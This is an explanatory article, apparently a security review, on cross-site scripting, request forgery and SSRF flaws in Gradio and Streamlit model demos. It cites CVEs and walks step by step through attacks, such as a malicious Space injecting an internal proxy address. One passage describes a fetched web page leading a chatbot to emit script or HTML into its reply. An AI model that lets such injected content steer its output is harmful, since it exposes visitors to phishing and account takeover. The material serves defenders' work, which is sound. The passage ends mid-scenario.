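# Web vulnerabilities in Gradio and Streamlit apps: cross-site scripting, server-side request forgery and code injection

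## How a model demo works and what an attacker could want from it

Gradio and Streamlit are open-source Python frameworks for building web pages without writing web code. A developer who has trained or downloaded a machine-learning model writes a few lines of Python that name the inputs and outputs. The framework then creates the page, runs the web server and handles the traffic between them. The resulting web app, through which people use the model, is called a model demo. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, maintains Gradio, and the data company Snowflake owns Streamlit. Both frameworks change quickly. Streamlit's *2026 release notes* (2026) list fifteen feature releases between January and early November, most recently 1.67.0, and Gradio's *Changelog* had reached version 6.32.0 by mid-November.

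Usage figures are patchier. In October 2024, Hugging Face's *A Security Review of Gradio 5* (2024) reported more than 6 million Gradio installs a month, which measures package downloads rather than running apps. The same post counted over 470,000 Gradio apps on Spaces, the company's hosting service. For Spaces as a whole, *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) collected metadata on 938,602 public apps by December 2025. About three-quarters of these had a downloadable container image, and most of the rest were static pages. Such totals don't count Streamlit apps separately. According to Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview*, developers on Spaces now choose between Gradio, Docker and static HTML, so Streamlit apps are deployed as Docker apps.

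### One request through a Gradio app

For a small app that removes the background from a photograph, the developer writes a function that accepts an image and returns an image, then sets up one Gradio image box for the input and another for the output. When a visitor drops a photo into the input box, the browser uploads the file and the server saves it in Gradio's cache, a temporary folder on the machine that runs the app. The browser then sends the server a request to run the function.

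Programs can make the same request without opening the page, in two steps that Gradio documents. The first request sends a list of inputs, one for each input box, and the server returns an event id. The second request uses that id to open a stream, over which the server sends any intermediate results and then a notice of completion or error. The server also sends a heartbeat every 15 seconds to keep the connection alive.

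Gradio converts the photo before passing it to the developer's function. Each input component has its own pre-processing code and each output component its own post-processing code, according to *Auditing Gradio 5, Hugging Face's ML GUI framework*, the security firm Trail of Bits' account of its 2024 audit. For an image, pre-processing produces a NumPy array, which is a grid of numbers giving the red, green and blue values of each pixel. The function passes the array to the model, which computes a new one. Post-processing turns the new array back into an image file, saves it in the cache and sends the browser a web address for it. The browser then fetches the file and displays the cut-out photo.

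An attacker can step in at several points on this path. Gradio automatically creates an address for the function, so anyone who can reach the app can bypass the page and send the function inputs that the page would never produce. Limits enforced only in the page do not apply to these requests. A direct caller also supplies a web address instead of uploading a file, and the server fetches whatever is there.

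The cache also matters because all visitors share it. According to Gradio's *Security and File Access*, any user of a running app can fetch any cached file by its address, including other people's uploads. The addresses contain a long string of letters and digits, so an outsider would have trouble guessing one, but the app doesn't check who is requesting the file. Gradio deletes cached files on a schedule only if the developer turns on a setting that is off by default.

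### The same request in Streamlit

A Streamlit developer writes one script, rather than a separate function for each button, and the server runs it from top to bottom. According to *Gradio Cheatsheet* (Balamuta, 2026), Streamlit reruns the whole script on every interaction, while Gradio runs nothing until an event calls the function attached to it.

In a Streamlit version of the photo app, the visitor's browser loads the page and opens a WebSocket, a connection that stays open in both directions. The server runs the script, which draws an upload box and gets no file from it. The visitor picks a photo, the browser uploads it, and the server runs the script again. This time the upload box returns a file, so the script converts the photo, calls the model and displays the result. If the visitor then moves a slider, the browser sends the current values of the page's widgets and the script runs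 a third time. Developers normally keep the model in memory with a caching command so that reruns don't reload it.

Two features reduce how often the whole script reruns. A developer can mark part of a script as a fragment that reruns alone. Since October 2026, every widget that holds a value has also had a mode that keeps changes in the browser until something else triggers a run.

Streamlit used a Python web server called Tornado until 29 April 2026, when version 1.57.0 made Starlette and Uvicorn the default. Older descriptions of Streamlit's internals, and older advisories about how it handles files and connections, may therefore describe code that a current installation does not run.

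Streamlit's guide to this architecture explains that one server does the computing for every visitor. The app cannot see a visitor's files unless the visitor uploads them. Any outside program that the script starts runs on the server, with the server's permissions. The server also has to treat anything the browser sends as unreliable. For example, until a small fix in version 1.61.0 (August 2026), the server did not itself enforce the setting that greys out a widget, so a modified browser could still send a value for it. Version 1.67.0 added an experimental option, off by default, that lets AI agents and other programs use an app without its page, which brings Streamlit closer to Gradio in this respect.

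### Three ways of running a demo

A demo's model usually runs in the same Python process that serves its web page. Depending on how it is set up, the same code can serve one person or the whole internet. On the developer's own machine, Gradio by default creates only a local link, according to Gradio's *Sharing Your App*, and other people can use it only if the developer forwards the connection to them. Streamlit's default is a wildcard address, so its server accepts connections on every network interface, and a colleague on the same office network can often open the page if no firewall blocks it. A hostile site open in the developer's browser can try to send requests even to a purely local demo. Hugging Face's review lists two flaws of this kind among the risks to apps running locally.

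A share link opens that local app to the internet. The developer adds one argument to the launch command, and Gradio does the rest:

1. Gradio's code on the developer's machine asks a Gradio server for the address of a relay.
2. It opens an encrypted tunnel to the relay.
3. The relay publishes the app under a random address ending in gradio.live.
4. The relay passes each visitor's requests down the tunnel and the answers back up.

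Anyone with the link can connect for up to 72 hours, unless the developer sets a password. In Google Colab, a notebook service that many students use, Gradio creates the link automatically, according to Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*. Gradio's *Share Links and Share Servers* gives an undated figure of more than 5,000 apps on share links at any given time. The code and the model stay in one process on the developer's machine. A stranger's input therefore passes through a relay, in which Trail of Bits found serious flaws, and reaches a laptop or laboratory workstation that holds the developer's own files and is inside the local network.

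Hosting moves the app off that machine. On Spaces, an app that runs Python gets its own subdomain of hf.space and its own container, an isolated package of code and system files. The owner makes the app public, protected or private, and anyone on the internet can open a public one. Streamlit's *Share your app* describes a similar choice on Community Cloud, Streamlit's hosting service, where apps can be open to everyone or only to named viewers. Containers isolate apps from each other, but visitors to the same app may share its container, files and logs.

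Like a local demo, a hosted demo often loads the model into the same process that serves the page. It can also pass the work to a separate inference server, which holds the model and computes its outputs. Gradio has a built-in command for this, which connects an app to a model or a Space hosted elsewhere, including private Spaces. The weights are then no longer on the public-facing machine, but the demo still has a network route to the machine that holds them, and often a token that the inference server accepts.

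The separate subdomain matters because browsers use origins to decide which pages may read each other's data. An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port (https, the site's name and, usually, 443). Visitors see a Space inside a frame on huggingface.co, but the app in the frame comes from hf.space, a different origin, so a script in the app cannot read the page around it.

It does not get the visitor's session cookie for huggingface.co either. A session cookie is a secret string that a site gives the browser at login. The browser sends it back with every later request, so the user doesn't have to type the password each time. Anyone who steals the string can act as that user until it expires. The Hugging Face cookie does not carry over to hf.space, so the platform issues a separate token for private Spaces and adds it to the frame's address, as Gu and colleagues established. A Gradio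 app with its own password page sets its own cookie. Gradio's "session hash", a string chosen by the caller, groups the turns of one conversation but does not prove who sent them.

### What is worth attacking

The obvious target is the model's weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a trained model. Many demos run models that anyone can download from Hugging Face, so an attacker gains nothing by stealing their weights. A private model's weights are worth stealing because they are the product of whatever its owner spent on data and computing time. The process that runs the model has to be able to read the weights, so an attacker who can read files or run code with that process's permissions can usually read them too.

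An access token, a secret string that grants its holder the rights of an account, can be worth more to an attacker than the demo's model. Gu and colleagues found that Spaces passes a developer's secrets to the app as environment variables, named values that any code in the process can read. A stolen token with read rights may give access to all of the owner's private models, including ones the demo doesn't use, and a token with write rights lets the thief replace them. Database passwords and keys to paid services are also stored in these variables. Some demos hold visitors' tokens too, because Gradio can pass a visitor's token to the developer's function when the visitor signs in with a Hugging Face account.

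The GPU, the processor that does most of the model's arithmetic, costs money for as long as it runs. An attacker who gets code onto it can mine cryptocurrency at someone else's expense while the demo keeps giving normal answers. On Spaces, the developer pays by default, though some apps bill the user. A public demo already gives away GPU time, so the attacker gains the ability to use it for something other than the model.

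An attacker may also want the data that visitors submit. Visitors paste contracts into a summariser or upload photographs of their faces, and the app keeps copies in its cache. Developers who print inputs while debugging also put prompts into the runtime logs, where Gu and colleagues found both prompts and secrets. If the app runs on a developer's own machine, it may also be able to read personal files and reach printers, databases and other computers that are not exposed to the internet.

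An attacker may also want to exploit visitors' trust in what the page shows. Visitors assume that the label under an X-ray or the reply in a chat window came from the model. An attacker who alters or replaces that output before it is displayed can mislead them without touching the model's weights. This can do harm even if the model is public and the server holds no secrets.

### Names for the flaws

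Researchers who disclose a vulnerability usually obtain a CVE number for it, a public identifier made up of a year and a serial number. Most CVE entries also carry a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10 using a fixed set of questions. OSV's *CVE-2024-4325* (2024), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, concerns version 4.21.0 of Gradio and has a score of 8.6, or "high". The score is based on an attack over the network that requires no special conditions, no account and no help from a user. A successful attack exposes confidential data beyond the app itself, but does not alter data or stop the service.

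The flaw's score is the same wherever the app is installed. It is 8.6 both for a toy demo on a laptop with nothing else in reach and for a container running next to a company's inference server.

CVE-2024-4325 is a case of server-side request forgery (SSRF), one of three kinds of flaw that differ in where the attacker's input ends up. In SSRF, the input determines where the server sends a network request. In cross-site scripting (XSS), another visitor's browser runs the input as a script with the site's permissions. In code injection, an interpreter on the server, such as Python or the command shell, runs it as code. The photo app could be open to XSS through an uploaded file that contains a script, to SSRF through a web address submitted in place of a picture, and to code injection through a file name that the developer's function pastes into a shell command.

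## Cross-site scripting and other attacks through a visitor's browser

Some uploaded files can contain scripts. An SVG file, for example, is a drawing written as text, and the text may include JavaScript that a browser will run. If the photo app stores such a file and another visitor opens it from the app's address, the result is XSS. Browsers grant permissions by origin, so the script gets the same permissions as the app's own code, even though a stranger wrote it.

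### How the script reaches the visitor

Security researchers classify XSS by how the script reaches the victim's browser. In stored XSS, the server keeps the attacker's script, for example in an uploaded file or a saved chat, and sends it to anyone who later opens that file or chat. In reflected XSS, the attacker puts the script in a link to the site. When a victim follows the link, the server copies the script from the URL into the page it returns, without storing it.

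DOM-based XSS happens inside the browser. The DOM (document object model) is the browser's working copy of a page, which the page's own JavaScript can change. Some pages take text from their address and insert it into the DOM as HTML. An attacker who controls that text can insert a script into the page, even if the server never receives the text.

DOM-based XSS stretches the definition of XSS as a flaw that makes a site deliver an attacker's script, because the site delivers only its own code, which then runs the attacker's script in the browser. This type matters for Gradio and Streamlit because both build most of the page in the browser from data that the server sends. A chat message can be harmless text on the server and become a script only when the page inserts it as HTML. Such a flaw is both stored XSS, because the server kept the script, and DOM-based XSS, because the text became code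 in the browser.

Streamlit versions 0.63.0 to 0.80.0 had a reflected XSS flaw. An attacker could craft a link to an app with JavaScript in it, and the server returned the JavaScript unchanged in the page, according to MITRE's *CVE-2023-27494*. Streamlit's developers merged a fix on 21 April 2021 but published no advisory until March 2023, according to GCVE's copy of the advisory, *GHSA-9C6G-QPGJ-RVXW* (2023). For almost two years, developers on an old version had no advisory saying that upgrading would fix a security flaw. The 2024 and 2026 entries in GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Streamlit package* concern file paths and SSRF.

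### The Gradio upload flaw

Trail of Bits found a case of stored XSS in Gradio during its 2024 audit. The flaw, CVE-2024-47872, affected every version before 5.0 and any app that accepts uploads, according to MITRE's *Cross-site Scripting on Gradio server via upload of HTML files, JS files* (2024). Against the photo app, an attack would go like this:

1. The attacker uploads an HTML or SVG file that contains a script, and the server accepts it in place of a photo.
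2. The server saves the file in its cache and gives it an address on the app's own origin.
3. The attacker persuades another visitor to open that address, for example by sending a link.
4. The server returns the file, and the visitor's browser displays it as a page.
5. The browser runs the script with the app's permissions. The script can read what the app shows this visitor and send the app requests in the visitor's name.

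The long, hard-to-guess addresses in Gradio's cache do not prevent this attack, because the attacker uploaded the file and knows its address. Whether the script can attack the app depends on how the visitor opens the file. An SVG that a page shows as an image does not run its script, and a file that the visitor saves and opens from disk no longer has the app's origin. A JavaScript file opened on its own appears as plain text and runs only if another page loads it. Some content security policies would then allow it because it comes from the app's own address.

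The auditors rated this flaw as more serious than the CVE record does. Trail of Bits' *Hugging Face Gradio* (2024) rates the upload flaw "high", as it does seven others among its 27 findings. GitHub, which issued the CVE number, scored it 6.9, or "medium", under CVSS 4.0. NVD's *CVE-2024-47872 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, repeats GitHub's score without adding its own assessment. GitLab's *CVE-2024-47872* (2024) gives 5.4, also "medium", under the older CVSS 3.1.

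The two medium scores are for different attacks. GitHub's score is for an attack that requires no account and no action by the victim. This fits poorly with the written description, in which logged-in users upload files and other users open them. The 5.4 score is for an attack that requires an ordinary account and some action by the victim. Both scores rate the loss of confidential data and the power to alter data as low.

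Changing those two answers about damage from low to high, and nothing else, raises the CVSS score from 5.4, which is "medium", to 8.7, which is "high". Low is a fair answer for an anonymous photo app, which has no accounts to take over, but high is fair for an app with a login, where Trail of Bits concluded that an attacker could take over users' accounts. The auditors also had reason to consider how common the flaw was, since it came with the framework and did not depend on a developer's mistake. The day after disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation in the CVE entry.

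Gradio's upload checks still needed fixing after version 5.0. The security firm Aikido reported in *gradio is vulnerable to Unrestricted File Upload* that versions 4.19.1 to 5.9.1 mishandled files' extensions and declared types, and that 5.10.0 fixed this. Aikido gives malware as its example of the danger, rather than a script in a visitor's browser, so the report is weak evidence of a second XSS flaw.

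### Attacks from another site

A hostile page can also attack a demo without injecting script into it. The page's own script, running under the attacker's origin, makes the visitor's browser send requests to the demo. Browsers allow many such cross-origin requests because ordinary sites use them to load images and submit forms. Depending on how the demo set its cookies, the browser may attach them to the request, and the server then treats it as coming from the logged-in visitor.

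In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a hostile page makes the visitor's browser send a harmful request, such as one that uploads a file or starts a job. The page does not need to read the reply, and the browser normally prevents it from doing so. A server can relax that rule with cross-origin resource sharing (CORS) headers, which tell the browser which other origins may read its replies. If the server allows too many origins, the hostile page can also read private data.

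Neither attack is XSS, because the attacker's script never gets the demo's permissions. A server can stop requests from other sites by checking their origin, but a script planted through XSS sends its requests from the demo's own origin and passes the check.

One reason for Gradio to have a permissive CORS policy is that developers embed demos in blogs and documentation, on sites that Gradio's maintainers cannot know in advance. Trail of Bits counted embedding among the uses that make secure defaults hard to choose. The firm also concluded that people who pick Gradio for its simplicity cannot be expected to write CORS policies or set cookie attributes, so the framework has to handle both by default.

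Until February 2024, Gradio allowed requests from every origin, according to *CVE-2024-1727*, an entry in the security company Miggo's database. A page on any site could therefore make a visitor's browser upload a large file to a Gradio app running on the visitor's own computer. CXSecurity's *Vulnerability CVE-2024-1727* (2024) classes the flaw as cross-site request forgery (CSRF), which fits because the file takes up disk space whether or not the page reads the reply. Gradio's developers knew of no attacks on real users, according to OSV's entry for the same flaw, *PYSEC-2026-1409* (2026).

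Gradio developer abidlabs (2024) explained the fix in *Tighten CORS rules*. The server compares each request's "Host" header, which gives the address the browser asked for, with its "Origin" header, which gives the origin of the page that made the request. If the host is localhost, the name a computer uses for itself, any origin given must also be localhost. Apps at public addresses are exempt, so other sites can still embed them.

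In the July 2024 audit, Trail of Bits found two gaps in this check and rated both "high". One was that the server skipped the check whenever a request had a cookie, as MITRE's *CORS origin validation is not performed when the request has a cookie* (2024) explains. Requests from logged-in users carry a cookie, so a hostile site could upload files or steal login tokens if its visitor was logged in to a local Gradio app.

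The other gap was that Gradio's list of accepted names for localhost included "null", according to NVD's *CVE-2024-47165 Detail*. Browsers send "null" as the origin when a page has none of its own, as in some sandboxed frames. Any site could therefore pass the check by creating such a frame.

In May 2025, *gradio <=5.29.1 Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Zhong, 2025) described how an attacker could get around the repaired check and steal sensitive data from apps meant to be internal. This is possible because the check applies only when the browser addresses the app as localhost, but a public domain name can also point to the visitor's own machine.

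| Flaw | What Gradio allowed | Affected versions | CVSS scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-1727 | Requests from any site to a local app | Before 4.19.2 | 4.3 (medium) |
| CVE-2024-47084 | Requests from any site, if they had a cookie | Before 4.44 | 6.9 (medium), 8.3 (high) |
| CVE-2024-47165 | Requests with the origin "null" | Before 5.0 | 6.9 (medium) |
| CVE-2025-5320 | Requests that get round the localhost check | 5.0.0 to 5.29.1 | 6.3 (medium), 3.7 and 2.9 (low) |

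GitHub scores the cookie flaw 6.9, and OSV's *PYSEC-2024-196* (2024) lists it at 8.3. The 8.3 is based on a serious loss of confidential data and the 6.9 on a limited loss, much as with the upload flaw.

The scores for the 2025 report are harder to defend. NVD's *CVE-2025-5320 Detail* (2025) gives 6.3, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1423* (2026) gives 2.9 under the same version of CVSS. Both are based on the same ratings, but OSV's score also takes into account that someone has published a demonstration and that no attacks are known. Both scores assume that no confidential data leaks, which contradicts Zhong's description. If Zhong is right, both are too low. NVD's entry records that the vendor did not respond to the report. OSV's entry does not name a fixed version, so it does not show whether releases after 5.29.1 fixed the vulnerability.

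### What the attacker gains from different demos

If the photo app is a public Space with no login, an attacker doesn't gain much from XSS. A script in the app can read the photo a visitor uploads and change the result on the screen, but it cannot read huggingface.co or other people's Spaces. Loose CORS rules matter even less, since anyone can send requests directly to a public app and read the replies.

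Separate subdomains isolate Spaces from one another in the browser, but they did not always do so on the server. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2178* (2026) describes a flaw in Gradio's proxy, the part of its server that fetches content from Spaces on a visitor's behalf. The proxy used one HTTP client for all visitors. An attacker's Space could give that client a cookie valid for the whole parent domain, which the client then sent with requests to legitimate Spaces. No script runs in a visitor's browser, so this flaw, CVE-2026-48545, is not XSS.

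An attacker's script can do the most harm in apps with a login, because it can do whatever the visitor's account can do. Making the session cookie unreadable to scripts doesn't prevent this, because the browser still attaches the cookie to requests the script sends. In its write-up of the audit, Hugging Face said that the upload flaw and both gaps in the origin check could lead to account takeover in apps with a login.

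The Trail of Bits audit also found that Gradio left upload and file addresses exposed in apps that use OAuth, the system for signing in through another service such as Hugging Face, and rated the finding "medium". This weakens another benefit of requiring a login, which should reduce the number of possible attackers by preventing strangers without an account from uploading anything.

*TRA-2026-11*, an advisory from the security company Tenable, concerns Gradio apps that used Hugging Face sign-in but ran outside Spaces. Before version 6.6.0, Gradio replaced the real sign-in in these apps with a simulated one. The server put its owner's Hugging Face access token in the visitor's session cookie, where the visitor could easily decode it. Anyone who could reach the app could start the sign-in and collect the token, without XSS or any action by another user.

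The main danger to an app on localhost is requests from hostile sites, which work only if the developer visits a hostile page while the app is running. XSS is a smaller risk because strangers cannot connect to the app, so they have no direct way to plant a script in it. In old versions, the two attacks could in principle be combined. A hostile page could upload an HTML file containing a script to the local app, read the file's address from the reply and send the browser there. The script would then run with the local app's permissions.

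### Chatbots that display HTML

Outsiders can influence a chatbot's reply, even though it looks like the app's own text. A language model generates its reply from everything in its input, which may include an uploaded document or a web page that the app fetched. If that material contains HTML, or an instruction to write some, the model may include the HTML in its reply. Telling the model not to do so does not reliably prevent this, so the app has to treat the model's output as untrusted, like text typed by a stranger.

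Whether the result is XSS depends on who wrote the script and whose browser runs it. A visitor who gets a chatbot to return a script that runs only in their own browser has attacked nobody else, so this isn't XSS. It is XSS if the script came from a web page that the visitor asked the chatbot to summarise, because the page's author has then attacked the visitor. It is also XSS if the app saves a reply containing the script and shows it to someone else. The web page attack is harder to guard against because the page's author never has to contact the app.

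By default, when an app displays Markdown, a simple notation for formatted text, Streamlit shows any HTML in it as plain characters. Developers can set `unsafe_allow_html=True` to render the HTML instead, and they often do so to add colours or special layouts. Streamlit's current documentation tells developers not to use the option to rebuild parts of the interface. An older Streamlit page "strongly" advised against using it at all.

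*Why is using HTML unsafe?*, a thread on Streamlit's forum, explains that the option is called unsafe, even though Streamlit removes script tags, because HTML injection is a separate attack from running JavaScript. For example, a chatbot reply could contain a fake login form that sends any password the visitor enters to the attacker. This is not XSS, because no script runs.

Streamlit has a separate command, `st.html`, for developers who want to use HTML. It passes the HTML through DOMPurify, a library that strips out dangerous parts, and ignores JavaScript unless the developer sets `unsafe_allow_javascript=True`. The content goes directly into the app's page rather than into a frame, so any script that runs has the app's permissions. Streamlit warns developers never to pass untrusted input with JavaScript switched on, which rules out passing a chatbot's replies.

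Sanitising HTML can fail even with JavaScript off. A library such as DOMPurify has to predict how the browser will interpret the HTML, and the browser sometimes interprets it differently. W3C's *HTML Sanitizer API*, a draft for building sanitising into browsers, calls the library approach fragile for this reason. It also warns that inserting strings of HTML into a page can run JavaScript in unexpected ways, so removing script tags alone would not be enough.

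Gradio leaves more to the developer. Its HTML component displays whatever HTML the app gives it, and Gradio's *HTML* lists no sanitising option. By default, the component's template is just the value, so a developer who connects a model's reply to it is treating the reply as HTML. Gradio's *Custom Components with gr.HTML* warns that untrusted input in the component's template or start-up script could lead to XSS. Gradio's Markdown and Chatbot components are safer for displaying a reply. In Gradio 5, both sanitised HTML unless the developer turned off the `sanitize_html` setting.

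There is little public evidence of this flaw in Gradio's own chat components. The site huntr, which pays researchers for reporting bugs, lists a May 2024 report titled "XSS Stored in ChatInterface", referring to Gradio's ready-made chatbot, but the title alone does not establish that the flaw was real. Another Gradio report from 2024 alleged XSS through PDF output, and huntr marked it "not applicable".

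## Server-side request forgery and the route to the inference server

A demo's server can usually reach machines that its visitors cannot. The photo app, for example, may send its images to an inference server that has no password because a firewall keeps outsiders away from it. An attacker who finds an SSRF flaw in the app can give it the inference server's address, and the app will send a request there from inside the network. The request looks like the app's normal traffic, so the inference server answers it.

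### How much control the attacker gets

Some SSRF flaws are far more useful to an attacker than others, mainly because the server returns the reply to the forged request. In a blind SSRF, the server sends the request but does not return the reply. The attacker can still work out which internal machines exist by timing the request or noting whether it fails. In a full-read SSRF, the server returns the reply, so the attacker can read internal pages from outside. The security company Security Arsenal treats this as the difference between scanning a network and taking credentials from it directly.

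What an attacker can do through SSRF also depends on the request method. A GET request asks a server for something, while a POST request sends it data to act on. By convention GET changes nothing, though not every internal service follows this. SSRF flaws in demos often allow only GET because they tend to occur in code that downloads things.

The attacker may also control only part of the destination. For example, they might be able to choose the page but not the machine, or the machine but not the protocol. CVSS has no separate metric for any of these limits, so scorers have to account for them in the general impact ratings. This helps to explain why scores for the same SSRF flaw can differ so much.

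### Why a demo fetches addresses at all

SSRF is mainly a risk for apps that fetch addresses chosen by someone else, which Gradio needs to do for several features. The simplest, as in the photo app, is accepting a picture or video by web address instead of as an upload.

An app built around somebody else's Space must fetch that Space's configuration, which describes the input and output boxes, before it can draw the page. When the remote model produces an image, Gradio can route the visitor's request for the file through the local app's proxy. If the Space is private, this lets the app attach the developer's access token without giving it to the browser.

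These addresses come from different people. The caller supplies the address of a picture, the developer names the Space to load, and the Space's owner writes its configuration. Most of Gradio's SSRF flaws arose because the code accepted an address from one of them without checking it properly.

### The recurring flaw in Gradio, 2023 to 2024

In June 2023, Gradio's maintainers disclosed that visitors to a shared app could make its host machine request any URL. This was one of two flaws covered by CVE-2023-34239, and the only remedy for versions before 3.34.0 was to take the app down, according to GitHub's *Gradio vulnerable to arbitrary file read and proxying of arbitrary URLs* (2023). An attacker with a share link could have explored the developer's home or university network.

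The fix still relied on no other part of Gradio sending requests for a visitor. In December 2023, the maintainers reported that the `/file` route, which returns files, could also send such requests. GitHub's *Gradio makes the `/file` secure against file traversal and server-side request forgery* (2023) covers this flaw, CVE-2023-51449, and a way to read the machine's own files through the same route. Version 4.11.0 fixed both.

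The next flaw, CVE-2024-2206, was in how Gradio built the list of addresses that its proxy could contact. Gradio added an address to this list, `replica_urls`, if a request for the app's main page or configuration carried it in an `X-Direct-Url` header. The list's name suggests that the developers meant it for copies of the same app. But any visitor can set a header, so an attacker could add an address and then ask the proxy to fetch it. This could expose endpoints inside a Space that outsiders should not reach, according to OSV's *gradio Server-Side Request Forgery vulnerability* (2026). The earlier fix to the file route did not protect this list.

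Version 4.18.0 fixed the header flaw, but Gradio still did not sufficiently check web addresses given as a model's input before downloading from them. Requests to run the developer's function go to the `/queue/join` route, and each file in such a request has a path. If the path was a web address, the server downloaded the file from there. OSV's *Server-Side Request Forgery in gradio* (2024) explains that an attacker could use this flaw, CVE-2024-4325, to reach the local network or Amazon's metadata service. Cloud providers run metadata services at a fixed internal address to give each rented machine information about itself, often including temporary credentials for the owner's cloud account.

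OSV's entry, from June 2024, lists 4.36.0 as the last affected version. Four months later, GitHub's *Gradio vulnerable to SSRF in the path parameter of /queue/join* (2024) described what looks like the same flaw under a new number, CVE-2024-47167. It involves the same route and an asynchronous version of the same download function, and it affects every version before 5.0. Either the releases after 4.36.0 had not fixed the flaw, or their new check could be bypassed. For developers who could not upgrade, the maintainers suggested accepting only trusted sites and refusing internal addresses, neither of which the old code did reliably.

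Gradio kept the downloaded content in its cache on the server. Anyone who knows a cached file's address can open it, so a blind flaw could become a full-read one. How easily an attacker learns the address depends on the app, and an app that shows visitors their own input reveals the address.

Wiz's *CVE-2024-47167* lists this flaw at 9.8 ("critical") under CVSS 3.1 and 6.9 ("medium") under CVSS 4.0. The 9.8 is for a flaw that leads to serious data exposure, tampering and disruption, which together amount to losing the server. SSRF can lead to that if an internal service carries out any request it receives, but 6.9 is closer to the risk for a demo that can't reach such a service.

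### A malicious Space

Version 5.0 dealt with addresses from callers but not with addresses from other Spaces. A developer can load somebody else's Space with `gr.load()`, for example to offer a second model next to their own. Until version 6.6.0, Gradio assumed that the remote Space would describe itself honestly. According to GitHub's *Gradio has SSRF via Malicious `proxy_url` Injection in `gr.load()` Config Processing* (2026), an attack on this assumption, CVE-2026-28416, works as follows:

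1. The attacker publishes a Space. In its configuration, the setting `proxy_url` should give the address to which other apps forward their requests, but the attacker enters an internal address instead.
2. A developer's app loads the Space with `gr.load()` and downloads the configuration.
3. Gradio adds the internal address to the proxy's list of permitted addresses without checking it.
4. The attacker visits the developer's app and asks its proxy for a page at that address.
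5. The proxy finds the host on its list, fetches the page and returns it to the attacker.

Every Gradio app has the proxy, and the developer does not have to turn it on. If the app has a login, only logged-in visitors can use the proxy. The route accepts only GET requests, but it returns the reply, so this is a full-read SSRF.

Gradio compared only the host, meaning the machine's name or IP address, with its list and ignored the port and the page. An attacker could therefore request any page on any port of a listed machine, but had to choose the machine in advance, when writing the configuration. Localhost and the cloud provider's metadata service are two choices that require no knowledge of the victim's network.

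The attack depends on a developer loading the attacker's Space. Developers do build on strangers' Spaces, and a Space that was harmless when the developer chose it could have a different configuration the next time the app starts. However, the scorers assumed that nobody but the attacker has to do anything, which gave an official score of 8.2 ("high"). Counting the developer's action would have lowered the score to 7.1, which is also "high".

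Red Hat's *CVE-2026-28416* (2026) lists the flaw in a company product, the chatbot service for Ansible, a tool administrators use to manage large numbers of computers. Such a service is likely to run inside a company network, where an attacker could read more data than on a network hosting only a small demo. Red Hat advised administrators not to load Spaces from unverified sources.

Version 6.6.0 fixed the flaw but kept another assumption, that the proxy could safely use one HTTP client, and so one cookie store, for every Space. That assumption led to CVE-2026-48545, the cookie flaw mentioned earlier. An attacker with any Space could use it for session fixation, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-48545* (2026). In session fixation, the attacker makes victims use a session identifier that the attacker already knows.

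Suppose a legitimate Space uses a cookie to decide whose results to return. If it accepts the attacker's cookie, it handles all requests from the demo's visitors under the attacker's session. The visitors may then receive results the attacker prepared, or leave their own results where the attacker can open them. A Space can avoid this by ignoring session identifiers it did not issue.

In CVE-2026-48545, the attacker controls what the request contains but not where it goes, so the flaw is not SSRF. GitLab classifies it as session fixation and scores it 6.8 (medium), partly because the attack is complex and requires a user to take some action. Version 6.15.0 fixed it.

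### Redirects and Windows paths

Another vulnerability in Gradio's file route was reported in July 2026. Before version 6.20.0, an attacker could give the route a web address in place of a file, and it would redirect the user there. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59806* (2026), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classifies this as an open redirect. Its description also mentions "client-side SSRF" and the theft of a cloud machine's credentials.

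A redirect tells the client to request another address, so whether it counts as SSRF depends on which computer follows it and from which network. If a visitor's browser follows it, the new request comes from the visitor's computer and can't reach the demo's internal network or collect the demo's cloud credentials. The attacker gets a link that starts with a trusted address and leads to a hostile page, which is useful for phishing but is not SSRF.

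The client can also be a program on a server, such as a second Gradio app that fetches a file from the first. The request then comes from the second server's network and goes to an address the attacker chose. This is SSRF against the second server, even though the redirect came from the first. INCIBE's example of stolen credentials makes sense only in this case, because the metadata service responds to programs on the cloud machine itself. The attack INCIBE describes also starts with a server's response that contains a malicious description of a file, and a client program would then fetch that file. "Client-side" therefore seems to refer to the client program rather than to a browser.

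INCIBE scores the vulnerability 7.4 ("high") under CVSS 3 and 4.9 ("medium") under CVSS 4.0. The higher score suits a server that fetches files from other people's Gradio apps, and the lower one suits a demo that is only visited by people using browsers.

Streamlit's CVE-2026-33682 also fits the definition only loosely, because the attacker supplies a file path instead of a web address. Streamlit serves files that belong to an app's components, and a request for one of them includes its path. Until version 1.54.0, Streamlit resolved this path to a full location before checking it. On Windows, a path can name a folder on another computer, and merely resolving it makes Windows contact that computer over SMB, its file-sharing protocol. Windows then tries to log in, which sends the other computer a response calculated from the password of the account that runs Streamlit. That computer may belong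 to the attacker.

According to Snowflake's advisory, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-33682* (2026) reproduces, an attacker can relay this response to another internal service and log in there as the Streamlit account without knowing the password. The attacker can also try to guess the password offline by calculating the response for each candidate, which works if the password is weak. Even without capturing a response, an attacker can find out which internal machines share files by timing the server's connection attempts.

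This is SSRF because the attacker chooses where the server sends a network request, which does not have to be HTTP. The distinction between blind and full-read flaws is less useful here because the attacker wants the credentials the server sends and doesn't need the reply. The cause is a mistake in handling file paths, as in path traversal, but the damage happens before Streamlit opens any file.

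The flaw affects only apps on Windows, not the Linux containers in which hosting services normally run demos. A Streamlit dashboard on an office Windows machine is vulnerable if an attacker can connect to it. Blocking outgoing SMB traffic or refusing this older login method on the network prevents the theft. GitLab scores the flaw 4.7, assuming an attacker on a neighbouring network who can harm other systems. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2285* (2026) scores it 4.8, assuming an attacker anywhere who can harm only the Streamlit server. Both scores are "medium" and include a low rating for loss of data, which is hard to defend if the account has wide rights in the company.

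### What an attacker could get from an inference server

Suppose the photo app's developer moves the model to a separate inference server on the same machine. The server listens on an internal port and has no password, because only the demo is supposed to call it. The demo is public and runs a version of Gradio older than 6.6.0. Its developer has loaded an attacker's Space, whose configuration sets localhost as the forwarding address for requests.

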